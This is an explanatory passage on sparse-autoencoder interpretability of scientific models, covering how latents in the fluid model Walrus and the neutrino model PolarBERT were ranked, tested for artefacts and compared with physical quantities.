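Fluid dynamics has equations and well-studied quantities instead of labels. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald applied an SAE to one layer of Walrus, a model that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials move. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds.

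The SAE had over 20,000 latents, too many to inspect one by one. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald therefore used enstrophy to decide which deserved attention. Up to a constant factor, enstrophy is the squared vorticity added up over the whole flow:

enstrophy = ∫ |ω|² dA

where the vorticity ω measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. It needs no captions, and a simulation supplies it exactly.

When the researchers changed the parameters of the flow, groups of latents recurred in similar roles, but only intermittently, and the groups did not map cleanly onto standard physical decompositions. Walrus also systematically produced structures that were too spread out or too concentrated, and the researchers connected some of these errors to changes in which latents were active.

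The poor match has several possible causes. Enstrophy is a single number, so a whirl with an area of 4 and a vorticity of 1 counts as much as one with an area of 1 and a vorticity of 2. Ranking latents by enstrophy can therefore find those that matter for spin without separating large whirls from small ones. The SAE could also cause the intermittency. Ordinary SAEs switched to different latents when a handwritten digit moved across the frame, and they may do the same when a whirl moves. Walrus may also have learned to divide the flow in a way that physicists don't, but these results alone can't establish that.

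### Latents that match no known variable

Some latents go unmatched only because they lack a name. Suppose a latent in a robot's network becomes active when the hand is three seconds from contact, which is 0.3 metres away at 0.1 metres per second and 0.6 metres away at 0.2 metres per second. The latent may correlate poorly with both distance and speed, even though it depends only on those two. Researchers can check for this by training a flexible model to predict the latent from all recorded variables. If the model succeeds on new episodes, the latent is a combination of those variables.

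A latent may be an artefact if it disappears with another seed or appears equally well in an untrained network. The data can also produce structure that looks like a finding. In PolarBERT, 61 of the 91 latents that were active often enough to test varied with an event's horizontal direction. None had the sixfold pattern that the detector's hexagonal layout would produce, and the researchers think an uneven sample of events is a more likely cause than the layout.

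A causal effect doesn't establish what a feature represents either. One PolarBERT latent was stronger on average in brighter events, and removing it raised the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees. But strengthening it also hurt performance, and its correlation with brightness across individual events was only 0.05. The direction head seems to need this latent at its usual value rather than read brightness from it.

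The best candidate for a discovery in that study is an axis in the activations rather than a latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found it by calculating how strongly the direction head responds to small changes in each of the 256 numbers. This axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity, and two separate sets of events gave axes only 5.6 degrees apart. Moving activations along such sensitive axes changed the prediction. The main axis matched none of the physical quantities the researchers tried.

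The axis is a real property of this direction head, but what it means is still unclear. For the typical event, it explained none of the head's sensitivity, so a minority of events must account for the 98%. Its cosines with the two directions along which activations vary most were 0.62 and 0.52, which puts about 65% of its squared length in their plane, so it may largely reflect how the activations are spread out. Retraining PolarBERT from another seed would show whether the axis arises from the task or is specific to this network. To count as a discovery about neutrinos, the axis would also have to predict something that physicists could measure independently.

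The next tests for Walrus are simpler. Researchers could train several dictionaries at several layers, repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model, and shift the same flow sideways to see whether the same latents stay active. If the groups of latents passed these tests and still matched no standard decomposition, researchers could reasonably look for physics in them.
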